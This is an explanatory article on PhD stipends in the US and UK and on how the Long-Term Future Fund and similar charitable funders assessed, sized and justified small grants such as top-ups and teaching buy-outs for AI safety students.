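# Small grants to graduate students in AI safety: the Long-Term Future Fund and similar funders

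## How PhD students are paid, and where a small grant fits

Since 2017, a few charitable funds have made small grants, mostly between about $1,000 and $150,000, to people studying how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Much of the public record of these grants comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which announced in August 2026 that it would close. Its recipients included PhD students, people hoping to start a PhD, and people who had just finished one. Most PhD students in technical subjects already have an income from a university or a government, and a small grant usually has to fit around it.

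### Assistantships and studentships

A PhD student's two large costs are tuition and living expenses. The student pays living expenses from an allowance called a stipend, a word small funders also use for the pay of independent researchers who are not students. In the United States, students usually earn tuition and a stipend through a part-time university job called an assistantship. Teaching assistants help run courses, while research assistants work on a professor's project, often with money from an outside grant that the professor holds. According to Stanford's *PhD* pages on assistantships, a research assistant there works 20 hours a week during term in exchange for a salary and tuition. This work can contribute to the student's dissertation, which marking undergraduate homework seldom does.

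The University of Colorado Boulder's computer science department offers every PhD student it admits one of the two jobs. According to the university's *Funding Opportunities*, the offer covers tuition, fees, 91% of the health insurance premium and a stipend of $16,222.92 a semester in 2025–26, or about $32,400 for the academic year. The University of Maryland's *PhD in Computer Science* lists similar pay for the same year, from $30,800 to $33,100 depending on the student's education and experience. Wealthy private universities pay much more. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *FAQ* lists a 2025–26 rate of $4,269 a month for doctoral research assistants, or $51,226 over twelve months. Stanford's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions* summarises a contract with the graduate workers' union under which the minimum for a half-time assistantship rose from $56,348 a year in 2025–26 to $58,460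 in 2026–27.

The figures differ partly because MIT's and Stanford's are annual rates, while Maryland's covers nine and a half months, which works out at $3,240 to $3,480 a month. Rents near Stanford and MIT are also among the highest in the country.

PhD students in the United Kingdom are usually funded through a studentship, a fixed-term award for fees and living costs with no job attached. The main public funder is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the national research councils. UKRI gives money to universities, which choose the students and administer their stipends, usually for three to four years. Students cannot apply to UKRI directly. UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* lists a minimum stipend of £20,780 plus £5,006 for fees in 2025–26, and £21,805 plus £5,238 for fees in 2026–27. The minimum stipend was £14,553 in 2017–18, when the LTFF was getting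 started.

Much of that growth is recent. UKRI described the 8% increase of October 2025 as the largest in real terms since 2003. According to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students*, it was meant to bring students' take-home income into line with the national living wage. Students in London now receive at least £23,805. Universities may pay more than the minimum, but they must use other funds for anything beyond the value of their training grant.

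### Where the money runs short

American assistantships follow the teaching calendar, which leaves out summer. The University of Colorado Boulder does not include summer in its offer. The University of Maryland tells students they can earn more over the summer through further assistantships or internships at outside laboratories and companies. A Maryland student would need another $8,100 to $8,700 to keep the same monthly income for the two and a half months the assistantship doesn't cover. At Stanford, advisers provide summer support to only some research assistants. An internship at a technology company easily makes up the missing income, but it gives the company a large say in what the student works on.

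PhD students can be as short of time as they are of money. Boulder has a $6,000 summer fellowship for outstanding students who have taught for many semesters and, according to the department, missed out on research as a result. A teaching assistant who wants to stop teaching must find a professor offering a research assistantship or lose the stipend and tuition waiver. British students funded by research councils rarely face that choice, because UKRI doesn't allow universities to make teaching compulsory and requires them to pay for it separately from the studentship. It also recommends no more than six hours of teaching in any week.

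Overseas students in Britain face their largest shortfall in fees. UKRI's contribution covers only the home rate, which applies to UK and Irish nationals and to people with settled immigration status, subject to residency rules. The University of Warwick's *PGR Stipend & Fee Rates* gives the 2026–27 home fee as £5,238 and the overseas fee as £25,290 or £33,110, depending on the fee band. The difference is £20,052 a year in the lower band and £27,872 in the upper band, where it exceeds the whole minimum stipend. A university may waive the difference, cover it from another source or charge it to the student, but may not use UKRI money for it. This is the only fee shortfall that UKRI lets universities pass on to students. UKRI opened full studentships to international students from the 2021–22 academic year, with a normal limit of 30% of each year's intake (UKRI 2020). The limit now varies between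 councils.

A studentship ends on a set date, whether or not the thesis is finished. UKRI expects universities to design projects that a student can complete, thesis included, within the funded period. With narrow exceptions, it does not let universities spend training grant money on anything outside that period. Extensions are possible, for example after medical leave, but a student whose experiments took longer than planned may have to live on savings, a job or a grant from another funder.

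American departments vary more on this. The University of Maryland expects students to finish in four to six years and commits to funding them throughout if they make satisfactory progress. According to Kent State's *Financial Aid Support and Graduate Assistantships*, assistantships for PhD students generally last up to four years, and renewal depends on available funds. A student with four years of funding who took five or six to finish would need other money for the last year or two.

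University stipends don't cover the months before and after a degree. Most UKRI-funded students start in October, and universities usually begin recruiting for those places a year ahead, so a successful applicant can wait a long time for the first payment. They may want to spend that time learning machine learning or finishing a paper. After the degree, a graduate with a job offer may still be some months from their first salary.

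PhD students also have research costs, which departments cover unevenly. In recent years, most of Boulder's departmental awards for students presenting at conferences have been between $300 and $1,000, with a limit of one per student per academic year. The graduate school adds $200 for a domestic conference or $300 for an international one. UKRI's training grants include an allowance for consumables, equipment and travel, though UKRI describes it as a contribution to those costs.

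### The Long-Term Future Fund and similar funders

The LTFF was one of several funds run by EA Funds, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with using money and time to do the most good. Donors gave to the fund and its managers decided how to spend the money. The fund's stated aim was to improve humanity's odds of a long and flourishing future. In practice, it funded a great deal of AI safety work and some work on pandemics, nuclear war and forecasting. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each.

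Few grants were close to that average. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's account of its spending from January 2022 to April 2023, lists one grant of $745 to help someone take part in a summer course on machine learning safety and another of $401,537 for salaries and overheads at a new academic group on AI governance. The fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million in those sixteen months, more than a third of its lifetime total.

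The LTFF's fund managers investigated applications and recommended grants, usually part-time. In mid-2023 there were four permanent managers and five guests. Asya Bergal, the chair, worked at Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker that supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022.

The fund published its decisions in payout reports. For a minority of grants, a manager wrote several paragraphs of reasoning, often including doubts. For the rest, the public record is a name, a one-line description, an amount and a month. Fifty-two grantees in the 2022–23 period, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly, and many of the published entries are anonymous. Still, private funders rarely publish even this much about payments to individuals.

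Several other funders support similar work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on a panel of recommenders to assess applications, mainly from organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who has been a recommender three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had no time to investigate every promising application seriously. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme run by the Californian non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, promised quick decisions. Manifund is an online platform where applicants post proposals publicly and selected individuals, known as regrantors, give away budgets provided by larger donors. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund started in December 2023 with the LTFF's grantmaking team, to fund only work on catastrophic risks from AI, according to ARM Fund's *Grants*. The Center on Long-Term Risk Fund, attached to a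 London research group, supports work on preventing suffering on a vast scale in the future. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit with roots in nanotechnology, makes grants for AI safety and other technical fields.

### Four kinds of grant

The small grants that went to students and prospective students fall into four kinds, which match the shortages fairly closely.

A top-up adds money to a student's existing stipend. The LTFF, for example, gave Ondrej Bajgar $11,579 towards two years of an AI safety PhD at Oxford. A teaching buy-out replaces a student's teaching pay so they can spend those hours on research. Daniel Herrmann received $64,000 for this during a PhD on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Other grants pay for time outside a degree. Upskilling grants fund study to prepare someone for research, and bridge grants cover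 the gap between two positions. Conor McGlynn, for instance, received $17,220 to prepare for AI governance work before starting a PhD at Harvard. Grants for research costs cover computing, equipment and travel, and can be as small as the $2,500 Josiah Lopez-Wild received for a computer.

A student does not always gain the full amount of an outside grant. At Stanford, computer science students must report any other support they receive, and the university may then adjust its own award. Stanford's *Funding* adds that outside money is used first when a student has several sources for tuition or health insurance. In a department with rules like these, a badly structured top-up could save the university money.

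It is hard to say how many of the LTFF's grants went to doctoral students. Roughly twenty of the one-line descriptions that Bergal and colleagues give for 2022–23 mention a doctorate, but the true number of grants to doctoral students is higher. For example, they describe Marius Hobbhahn's $30,103 grant only as "Research on AI safety", while the ARM Fund describes the same grant as a nine-month stipend for independent research in parallel with his PhD.

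Multi-year named fellowships, such as the four-year awards in UT Austin's *Doctoral Fellowships*, pay a full stipend and usually tuition. Universities or governments award them by competition or nomination. The LTFF required each application to meet a minimum rating, called its funding bar, and would pay for a single semester, a laptop or a plane ticket.

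## How the Long-Term Future Fund judged applications and set amounts

The LTFF handled a request for a laptop much like a request for a year's pay. A fund manager investigated the application, scored it and checked the budget, and the fund approved the grant if the score was above the funding bar. Managers changed the bar several times as the fund's income rose and fell, so an application that succeeded in early 2022 could have failed a year later.

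### Applying

Until 2021 the LTFF ran three funding rounds a year, each drawing about 50 applications. In mid-2021 it began accepting applications at any time. EA Funds aimed to decide most of them within 21 days and all of them within 42, or sooner if the applicant had a deadline. It would consider requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and its examples of requests included student scholarships, teaching buy-outs and extra money for poorly paid academics.

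The fund's eligibility criteria, which Bergal and colleagues published at the request of its lawyers, excluded few people. Applicants could be starting a career, changing career or several years into one. They had to show that they had the skills for the proposed work or study, through past experience, credentials or an unusually good application. A grant also generally had to meet one of two conditions. Either the project itself could improve humanity's long-term prospects, in which case the applicant did not have to share the fund's aims, or the money would help someone do more useful work later in their career. A student with no publications could qualify under the second condition, but people applying on that basis, for a course or a conference trip for instance, had to show a strong interest in a priority such as AI risk or biosecurity.

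The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023.

### Investigation and scoring

Managers desk-rejected some applications, meaning they turned them down without a full investigation. The fund's published acceptance rates imply that this happened to about a quarter of applications between January 2022 and April 2023.

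Each remaining application went to one manager, called the principal investigator. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund explained that this manager weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score the application, and the average had to exceed the bar. By then most applications had only one investigator, and the chair checked the result. Managers tried to be precise only for applications near the bar. A score of 4 meant that the grant clearly passed, not that the manager thought it twice as valuable as a grant scored 2.

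How much a manager investigated an application depended on the size of the request and what the manager already knew. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind several small grants. Fabio Haenel asked for $1,571 to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy. The head of EA Funds had met Haenel and liked him, and because the sum was small, Bergal accepted Haenel's own opinion of the course. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economics PhD student at Stanford, received $11,440 to hire assistants for a study of how long the effects of ballot initiatives last. Referees described him as one of the most promising economists in effective altruism, and Bergal was more interested in what the grant would do for his career than in the study.

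Managers relied more on referees when they could not judge the work themselves. Oliver Habryka recommended $100,000 for the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. Habryka had not engaged much with her theory of AI alignment and relied mostly on other people's opinions of it. Habryka also recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner, despite long-standing doubts about the direction of Turner's research. Turner had repeatedly produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed a funder was partly wrong.

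According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund aimed to rely for this kind of judgement on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations and only a little on grants. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, so they had limited time for each application. One manager guessed that they made explicit cost-benefit estimates for only 5% to 20% of grants. More often they compared an application with a typical grant that had only just passed.

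When managers disagreed, they voted. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety. The investigator strongly supported the grant, and it passed the vote even though two managers who had looked at it closely doubted that it met the bar. The fund generally approved a grant that one manager found very exciting if the others were neutral, because the managers believed that one person's enthusiasm was a better sign of a possible large success than mild approval from everyone. This favoured unusual applicants who happened to reach a sympathetic manager, and it made the choice of investigator matter a lot.

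### Setting the amount

The investigator also reviewed the budget. For living costs, managers commonly started from about 70% of what the person could earn in industry, especially for new grantees without a track record.

According to Bergal and colleagues, the manager estimated the applicant's industry salary for similar work where they planned to live, then compared 70% of that salary with the amount requested. If the two were close, the applicant got what they had asked for. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The chair and Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, then reviewed the figure.

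Under the rule, someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would receive $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. That is close to the $50,000 that Joseph Bloom, Nicky Pochinkov and Rusheb Shah each received for six months of research or study in 2022–23. Other six-month stipends in the same period were far higher or lower. The last column below shows the industry salary each grant would imply if the manager had followed the rule exactly.

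| Recipient | Six-month stipend | Annual rate | Implied industry salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely Szucs | $70,000 | $140,000 | $200,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | $100,000 | $143,000 |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 | $80,000 | $114,000 |
| Felix Hofstätter | $25,383 | $50,766 | $73,000 |
| Mateusz Bagiński | $14,136 | $28,272 | $40,000 |
| Iván Godoy | $6,000 | $12,000 | $17,000 |

Local pay probably explains part of the spread. Godoy, for example, planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires. Modest requests probably explain more of it, because managers seldom granted more than an applicant requested.

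Habryka wanted applicants to be able to work out a reasonable figure for themselves. Pay far below industry levels would drive capable people into ordinary technology jobs, while generous pay with little supervision would attract people looking for easy money. Parikh added that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that the fund gave them no health insurance, office or job security. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover such costs. On that estimate, a $105,000 grant is worth about the same as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500.

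The rule sets pay for full-time work by someone with no other income, so it does not settle how much to add to a student's stipend. A PhD student already receives money for research and would probably do much of it without a grant. If the student who could earn $150,000 had a $32,000 assistantship at the University of Maryland, the rule would produce a top-up of $73,000 a year. By comparison, Ondrej Bajgar's grant at Oxford was less than $5,800 a year for two years.

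A manager could instead cover the gap between the stipend and the cost of living, or pay for the extra hours of research the money would allow. These methods can produce very different amounts for the same student, and Bergal and colleagues give no separate formula. The calculation is easier when the fund has already agreed on a full-time budget. Zhang and colleagues describe an independent biosecurity researcher who applied for a year's stipend and found most of the money elsewhere while the fund was still considering the request. The LTFF paid the remaining $17,000.

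### The argument over pay

Commenters objected to the 70% rule when the managers posted their 2022–23 report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site. One noted that most of the individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research and asked why the fund did not match academic pay. Another answered that universities compensate professors partly with prestige and tenure, which the LTFF could not offer, so its grants were more like industry jobs. Commenters also disagreed about what academics earn. One found a computer science professor at Berkeley with a salary of more than $300,000, while another pointed out that most grantees were closer in seniority to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and new professors.

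The comparison with industry makes sense for an engineer who would otherwise stay at a technology company, but it is harder to defend for someone choosing between independent research and a PhD. At $105,000 a year, a grantee receives $8,750 a month, about two and a half times the monthly pay of a doctoral assistant at Maryland. Pay at this level gives people a financial reason to delay or leave a doctorate, even if they would learn more in one.

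A commenter whose organisation treats patients in rural Uganda found it hard to accept spending $100,000 on six months of one person's work when the same money could treat more than 50,000 people. That objection applies to all AI safety spending as much as to salaries, and the commenter acknowledged that it came from different priorities.

Habryka was also unsure about the rule. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and a large source of effective altruist money disappeared, many projects could no longer afford their earlier salaries. Habryka thought it plausible that the fund should pay much less, and accept losing some talented people, to cope better with such shocks. The managers fairly often offered applicants less than they asked for. A 20% cut makes a grant 25% more cost-effective if the work stays the same, which can lift a marginal application above the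 funding bar. But many applicants had alternatives that made a cut of that size unattractive.

### Waiting, payment and public reports

From January 2022 to April 2023 the median response time was 29 days, longer than the 21 days that EA Funds had aimed for in most cases. As of mid-2023, the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, raised by a few very long waits. One commenter on the 2022–23 report had applied at the end of April 2023, emailed twice over the next four months and received no reply. Delays like these could make a grant useless to a student who had to accept or refuse a teaching post before the start of term.

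Approval did not always lead to payment. In 2022–23 the managers recommended $13.0 million and the fund paid $12.16 million. Between May 2023 and March 2024 they approved 159 applications and the fund paid 141 grants. Some payments, such as Turner's $220,000, were still to come when the managers published these totals. Occasionally a recipient dropped the project. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, never took up the $10,000 the fund offered for a competition to build better measures of happiness.

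Managers sent their write-ups to grantees before publishing them, and from 2021 grantees could decline a public report altogether.

### How the bar moved

The bar was 2.0 until November 2022. The fall in donations after FTX's collapse left the LTFF with more applicants and less money per applicant, so the managers raised the bar to 2.5. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the grants the LTFF had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new bar, assuming the managers scored consistently over time.

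More grants cleared even the higher bar than the fund could afford. The LTFF spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870 left. Unsure how much it would raise, it put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of grants above the bar. At least one person who feared being among those affected had not heard of the hold. Bergal expected to make several of the grants after a round of fundraising. By August the bar was 2.9.

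The fund evened out its spending over a few months but did not usually save money from one year to the next. The managers thought large foundations could invest spare money better, and donors had complained in the past about funds that spent too slowly. With little in reserve, the fund raised its bar for applicants within months when donations fell.

The problem was harder to manage because the fund depended on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied nearly half its money in 2022 and employed its chair. A fund that relies so heavily on one donor is vulnerable if that donor changes its plans. Applicants also gain less from having two funders when one relies on the other for money and staff. In mid-2023, while the LTFF was short of cash, the two organisations began to separate. For a transitional period, Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants to the fund with a match of $2 for every $1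 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF had to raise $1.75 million elsewhere to receive the full amount.

Zhang and colleagues report that donors used up the whole match. They also report that the bar for funding peaked in about September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the time they wrote. Some dependence on Open Philanthropy remained, since it lists a grant of $602,000 for EA Funds' operating expenses in 2025.

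The effect on applicants is visible in the two most recent sets of acceptance figures.

| | January 2022 – April 2023 | May 2023 – March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Average paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Accepted, counting desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

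The acceptance rate fell by about half while the average grant stayed almost the same size, so the fund saved money by rejecting more applicants. Weaker applications probably don't explain the drop, because the managers thought application quality had risen in 2023.

The earlier rates may also slightly overstate the odds. The fund counted 878 applications and 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023, or 30%. The published 37.4% probably leaves out applications that were still undecided or had been withdrawn.

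### Applications near the bar

To show donors what extra money would buy, the managers published descriptions of typical applications near the funding bar. They changed and combined real cases to keep the applicants anonymous. Several of the cases involve students or recent graduates.

In the first list, from August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund grouped cases by how much money it would need to raise to fund them. A four-month stipend of $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety was above the 2.9 bar. A recent master's graduate who wanted $75,000 for nine months of work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations would have passed at a bar of 2.5 but might have failed at 2.9. An applicant with a computer science PhD asked for $85,000 to change research direction. An earlier grant for the same person to learn about machine learning safety had produced little, and the new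 request would have passed only at 2.0.

Some cheaper requests ranked lower. A machine learning PhD student's $2,000 trip to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference was below every bar the fund had used, because the managers did not think the research was especially valuable. A request for $12,000 towards a philosophy master's, for a student who had written a bachelor's thesis on existential risk, was also below every past bar. Applicants with small budgets could avoid a long investigation, but a small budget did not make up for a project the managers thought unimportant.

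Linch Zhang, one of the managers, described the most typical borderline applicant as a final-year undergraduate or recent graduate of an Ivy League or similar university who wanted time for independent research or study. This applicant had been to some reading groups or conferences and was above average but not exceptional. In some cases a well-known mentor was enthusiastic about the project but the managers were not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind scored just above the old bar of 2.0 and a little below 2.5. Thousands of students would fit the description, and their chances of being funded fell sharply in November 2022. A stronger record or clearer dedication would raise the score, and signs of dishonesty would lower it.

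In November 2023 the managers published a list of applications they had narrowly rejected. One student wanted $100,000 for the last 16 months of a PhD, to switch from the original topic to AI alignment. A recent master's graduate from Cambridge asked for $7,000 to finish a paper on how AI systems learn social norms, before starting a PhD on cooperative AI. A few months later the bar for funding had fallen, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to read the same list as examples of what the fund would now narrowly accept.

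In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published a third list, which mixed narrowly accepted applications with narrowly rejected ones without marking which were which. The entries included $40,000 for tuition and part of a stipend for one year of a doctorate on the security of biotechnology, and $175,000 for three years of PhD work on predicting how AI systems behave.

The lists are a rough guide, since the managers left out most of what they knew about each applicant, including how well the person suited the project. The fund's detailed write-ups give more of the reasoning. In 2021 it paid Aryeh Englander $100,000 to make up for lost income while he worked half-time at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and studied for a PhD at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Evan Hubinger, the manager responsible, called the grant "quite marginal" because Englander would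 do less potentially useful work at the laboratory and the degree would carry little weight elsewhere. But the laboratory does a great deal of research for the US government and required anyone leading an AI safety project to have a PhD, and Englander intended to stay. Hubinger decided it was worth paying for him to qualify.

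## Stipend top-ups, release from teaching, and support for a whole degree

The simplest way to classify a grant to a student is by the payment it replaces, if any. A top-up adds to an existing stipend, while a teaching buy-out replaces the pay from a teaching job. Support for a whole degree goes to someone who has no studentship or assistantship, or who gives up part of a salary to study.

The minimum useful size of a grant depends on its type. A student can use a top-up of almost any size. A teaching buy-out has to replace the lost pay, including any tuition the job covered, or the student ends up poorer. A student with a grant for half the cost of a degree can't start until they find the rest.

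Funders' labels don't always match these categories. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* calls its $83,343 grant to Anthony DiGiovanni, a statistics PhD student at the University of Michigan, a scholarship. But the money let him stop working as a teaching assistant, so it was in effect a buy-out. The same fund gave Johannes Treutlein a "top-up scholarship" of 75,310 Canadian dollars for a master's in computer science at the University of Toronto, but it paid his living costs for 17 months, as a full stipend would.

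### The case for paying students more

In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), Adam Gleave, an LTFF manager who had trained at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, explained his reasons for topping up stipends. He was writing about a $41,869 grant to an anonymous machine learning PhD student at Oxford for the third and fourth years of his degree. The student's stipend was £15,000 a year (about $21,000 at the time), so the grant roughly doubled his income. The student expected to spend the grant on things such as home office equipment, a cleaning service and meal replacements to save time cooking.

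Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would let a student in this position do two to eight more hours of productive work a week. Over a 50-week year that is 100 to 400 hours, so each hour would cost the fund $50 to $200. He would be very keen to buy an hour of the median junior AI safety researcher's time at $50, and still slightly in favour at $100. At $200 he leaned against it but was unsure.

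The case therefore depends on how valuable the student's research is, how much more of it the money produces, and whether someone else would have paid anyway. Gleave had doubts about all three.

He thought the right price for a particular person could be four times higher or lower than for the median researcher. At the point where he was only slightly in favour, that means anything from $25 to $400 an hour. This range is far wider than his range for the hours gained, so a manager would make a bigger mistake by misjudging the student than by misjudging how the student will use the money. He was also willing to pay slightly more for the time of people already in the field. He would rather have ten researchers who each produced 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produced one, because people in a larger field spend more time communicating, and a field's reputation depends partly on its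 average member.

A PhD student's research can be hard to value because students often work on whatever interests their supervisor and conference reviewers. The Oxford student had a theoretical paper on causal inference at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and was a joint first author of a paper in *Science* on government measures against COVID-19. Gleave thought the record at least as good as those of comparable students, but none of the work was aimed directly at the long-term future. He considered it reasonable for students to start by copying the people around them, since they get the best feedback on that work, provided they later move to something more important. The student was already considering work relevant to forecasting AI progress, and had done internships at two research groups concerned with AI risk.

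Even so, Gleave thought there was about a 25% chance that the student would not change direction within three years, in which case he would regret the grant. If the extra hours count only when the student changes direction, that risk raises a price of $100 an hour to about $133. He also noted that researchers tend to keep the same direction, because employers hire people for work similar to what they have already done.

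It is harder to tell whether money turns into research time. The estimate of two to eight hours was Gleave's own judgement, and each extra hour probably costs more than the last. Suppose a student hires a cleaner for two hours a week at $30 an hour. That costs $3,000 a year and saves 100 hours, or $30 per research hour if the student spends all of them on research. Once there are no more chores to pay someone else to do, extra money goes on a nicer flat or into savings. A student who already works as long as they can concentrate may gain no research hours, though a quieter flat or fewer money worries might improve the hours they have.

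*December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes an anonymous $30,000 grant to free up a technical researcher's time. Evan Hubinger, commenting on the grant, thought many people doing good work on AI safety spent too little on their own productivity. That is a good reason to fund someone who can't afford help, but if someone could afford it and hasn't thought of it, advice would be cheaper than a grant.

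The argument is strongest where stipends are low, which Gleave said was especially true outside the United States. It has weakened a little in Britain since he wrote, because the UKRI minimum stipend is £21,805 for 2026–27, compared with the £15,000 he mentioned, although prices have also risen. A top-up would probably free little extra research time for a Stanford student who already receives $58,460 a year.

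Gleave acknowledged that someone already doing a PhD would very likely finish it and stay in the field without the fund's help, so a top-up could only change how much they got done and how good a position they got afterwards. He thought that mattered because a student's record during a PhD affects later job offers, especially for academic posts. In principle he preferred paying for people to start a PhD, since that could change a whole career, but he rarely saw this happen because most talented applicants found money elsewhere. He expected that the LTFF's past PhD grants had mostly let people start sooner.

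Gleave also saw an indirect benefit if students came to expect that extra money was available. People who have worked for several years take a large pay cut to do a PhD and are more likely to have children or other dependants, so some might apply if they knew they could supplement the stipend. This benefit wouldn't justify any one top-up, and Gleave didn't think it applied to the Oxford student.

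### Top-ups from $2,305 to $100,000

The LTFF gave Dmitrii Krasheninnikov $85,530 to improve his productivity during a PhD at Cambridge. Gleave, who evaluated the application for Bergal and colleagues, relied on his earlier reasoning but had less reason to worry about this student's direction than he had with the Oxford grant. Krasheninnikov had already researched important topics in AI safety, and his supervisor, David Krueger, worked on them too. Gleave expected PhDs to go better when the student and supervisor shared interests.

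The published explanation doesn't give a period for the money. Over three years it would be $28,510 a year, and over four years $21,383. For the cost to fall to $100 an hour, Krasheninnikov would have to gain 855 hours of research in total, or roughly four to six hours a week. That is towards the middle of Gleave's range, so the grant depends on the extra money helping about as much as he hoped.

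Krueger could arguably have paid part of it. A few months earlier, the LTFF had given him $200,000 for his new research group, to spend on PhD students and computing as he thought best. A supervisor with unrestricted money can raise a student's pay, though this leaves less for new students.

Ondrej Bajgar's $11,579 grant at Oxford is much easier to defend. It comes to about $5,800 a year, so he needed to gain only 58 hours a year, a little over an hour a week, for the fund to pay $100 per hour gained. A student with a grant that size can spend it all on the cheapest ways to save time.

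Kai Sandbrink received $4,950 in 2021 for a PhD in experimental psychology at Oxford and another $3,950 in starting funds in April 2022. He planned to improve reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, using ideas from cognitive science. Gleave thought the case that this would make AI safer was tenuous. He expected most of the 2021 grant's value to come from preparing Sandbrink for his career, and he gave no estimate of hours. Sandbrink had a master's degree in neural computation from ETH Zurich and another in China studies from Peking University, where he hoped to spend part of his PhD. Gleave believed that more contact between Chinese and Western researchers would help them share safety techniques and agree on standards.

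This argument is hard to test for a grant of $4,950. A student with Sandbrink's background would probably have kept up his connection with China without the money, but the sum was small enough that a modest improvement in his chances would justify it.

Other small grants helped students with living costs. In late 2021 a PhD student in AI governance received $8,000 over five months ($1,600 a month) because the stipend was low and the city expensive. Gleave had heard good things about the student's work from experts and didn't want money problems to slow it down. Among the one-line entries for 2022–23, Bergal and colleagues list $6,500 for Egor Zverev's PhD and two grants, of $6,350 and $2,305, to Francis Rhys Ward, who was studying AI safety at Imperial College London. Ward's money also went towards community building.

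The Center on Long-Term Risk Fund gave much more to Caspar Oesterheld, who received $50,000 and then another $50,000 while he was a PhD student in computer science at Duke University. The managers expected the money to give him more time for research and let him travel more often to important collaborators. They thought this would be especially useful because he was likely to move to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that focused on his interests. By Gleave's measure, the $100,000 would have to produce 1,000 hours of work to cost $100 an hour. The travel could be worth more than the hours if it led to better research, but nobody can know in advance how much more.

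Splitting the money into several grants reduces the risk of backing the wrong student. The LTFF gave Alexander Turner $30,000 in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, while he was working towards his PhD. Habryka, who doubted Turner's research direction, could look at what each grant had produced before recommending another. By the third grant, he hardly investigated. Separate grants take more of the managers' time than a single payment, and the student can't rely on getting the next one.

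### The price of an hour released from teaching

A buy-out frees hours that a student would otherwise have to work, so a funder can predict its effect better than that of a top-up. The price per hour is the cost of the grant divided by the hours of teaching it replaces:

price per research hour = amount of the grant ÷ (hours of teaching a week × weeks of teaching)

Funders seldom publish how many hours a grant frees. DiGiovanni's grant is an exception. He estimated that giving up a teaching job in an introductory class would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, or 225 hours a semester. His initial grant was $36,080.69, or about $160 for each hour freed.

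DiGiovanni received a stipend of $2,700 a month for four months, a total of $10,800, or $48 for each hour released from teaching. The remaining $25,281, about 70% of the grant, paid the tuition that the teaching job would have covered.

DiGiovanni received the same amount for the next semester and $11,181 for the one after that. If the stipend and the hours stayed the same, the third payment left only $381 for tuition and came to $50 an hour. The average over all three semesters was $123 an hour.

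The table applies his teaching load to other grants for a rough comparison. It assumes 15 hours a week for two 15-week semesters a year, with no teaching in summer. It also assumes that Daniel Herrmann's grant lasted two years, because Bergal and colleagues don't give its length.

| Student | Grant | Period | Hours released | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony DiGiovanni, initial grant | $36,081 | one semester | 225 | $160 |
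| Anthony DiGiovanni, all payments | $83,343 | three semesters | 675 | $123 |
| Daniel Herrmann | $64,000 | two years (assumed) | 900 | $71 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | $27,450 | one year | 450 | $61 |
| Joel Becker | $42,000 | three years | 1,350 | $31 |

Daniel Kokotajlo was a philosophy PhD student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The Center on Long-Term Risk paid for him to have a year without teaching in 2018, which it expected to double his research time. Becker, a first-year economics student at New York University, received LTFF money to replace his teaching salary while he studied forecasting.

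These prices depend heavily on the assumed teaching hours and grant length. If the students taught 20 hours a week, every price would fall by a quarter, and at 10 hours a week it would rise by half. Herrmann's grant would cost $142 an hour if it lasted one year and $47 if it lasted three. Becker's low figure probably means he lost only his teaching pay and his tuition came from somewhere else.

On Gleave's scale, Becker's hours were a bargain, Kokotajlo's and probably Herrmann's were worth buying, and DiGiovanni's initial semester was doubtful unless he was much better than the median junior researcher. The managers of the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund did think highly of his previous research and had accepted him for a summer research fellowship.

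No student spends every freed hour on research. If a third of the time went on other things, the price of an hour of Kokotajlo's research would rise from $61 to $92. But teaching takes up more than its timetabled hours, because it breaks up the days and brings a lot of marking at the end of term. A student who has a whole semester free of teaching may do work that they couldn't have done in scattered afternoons.

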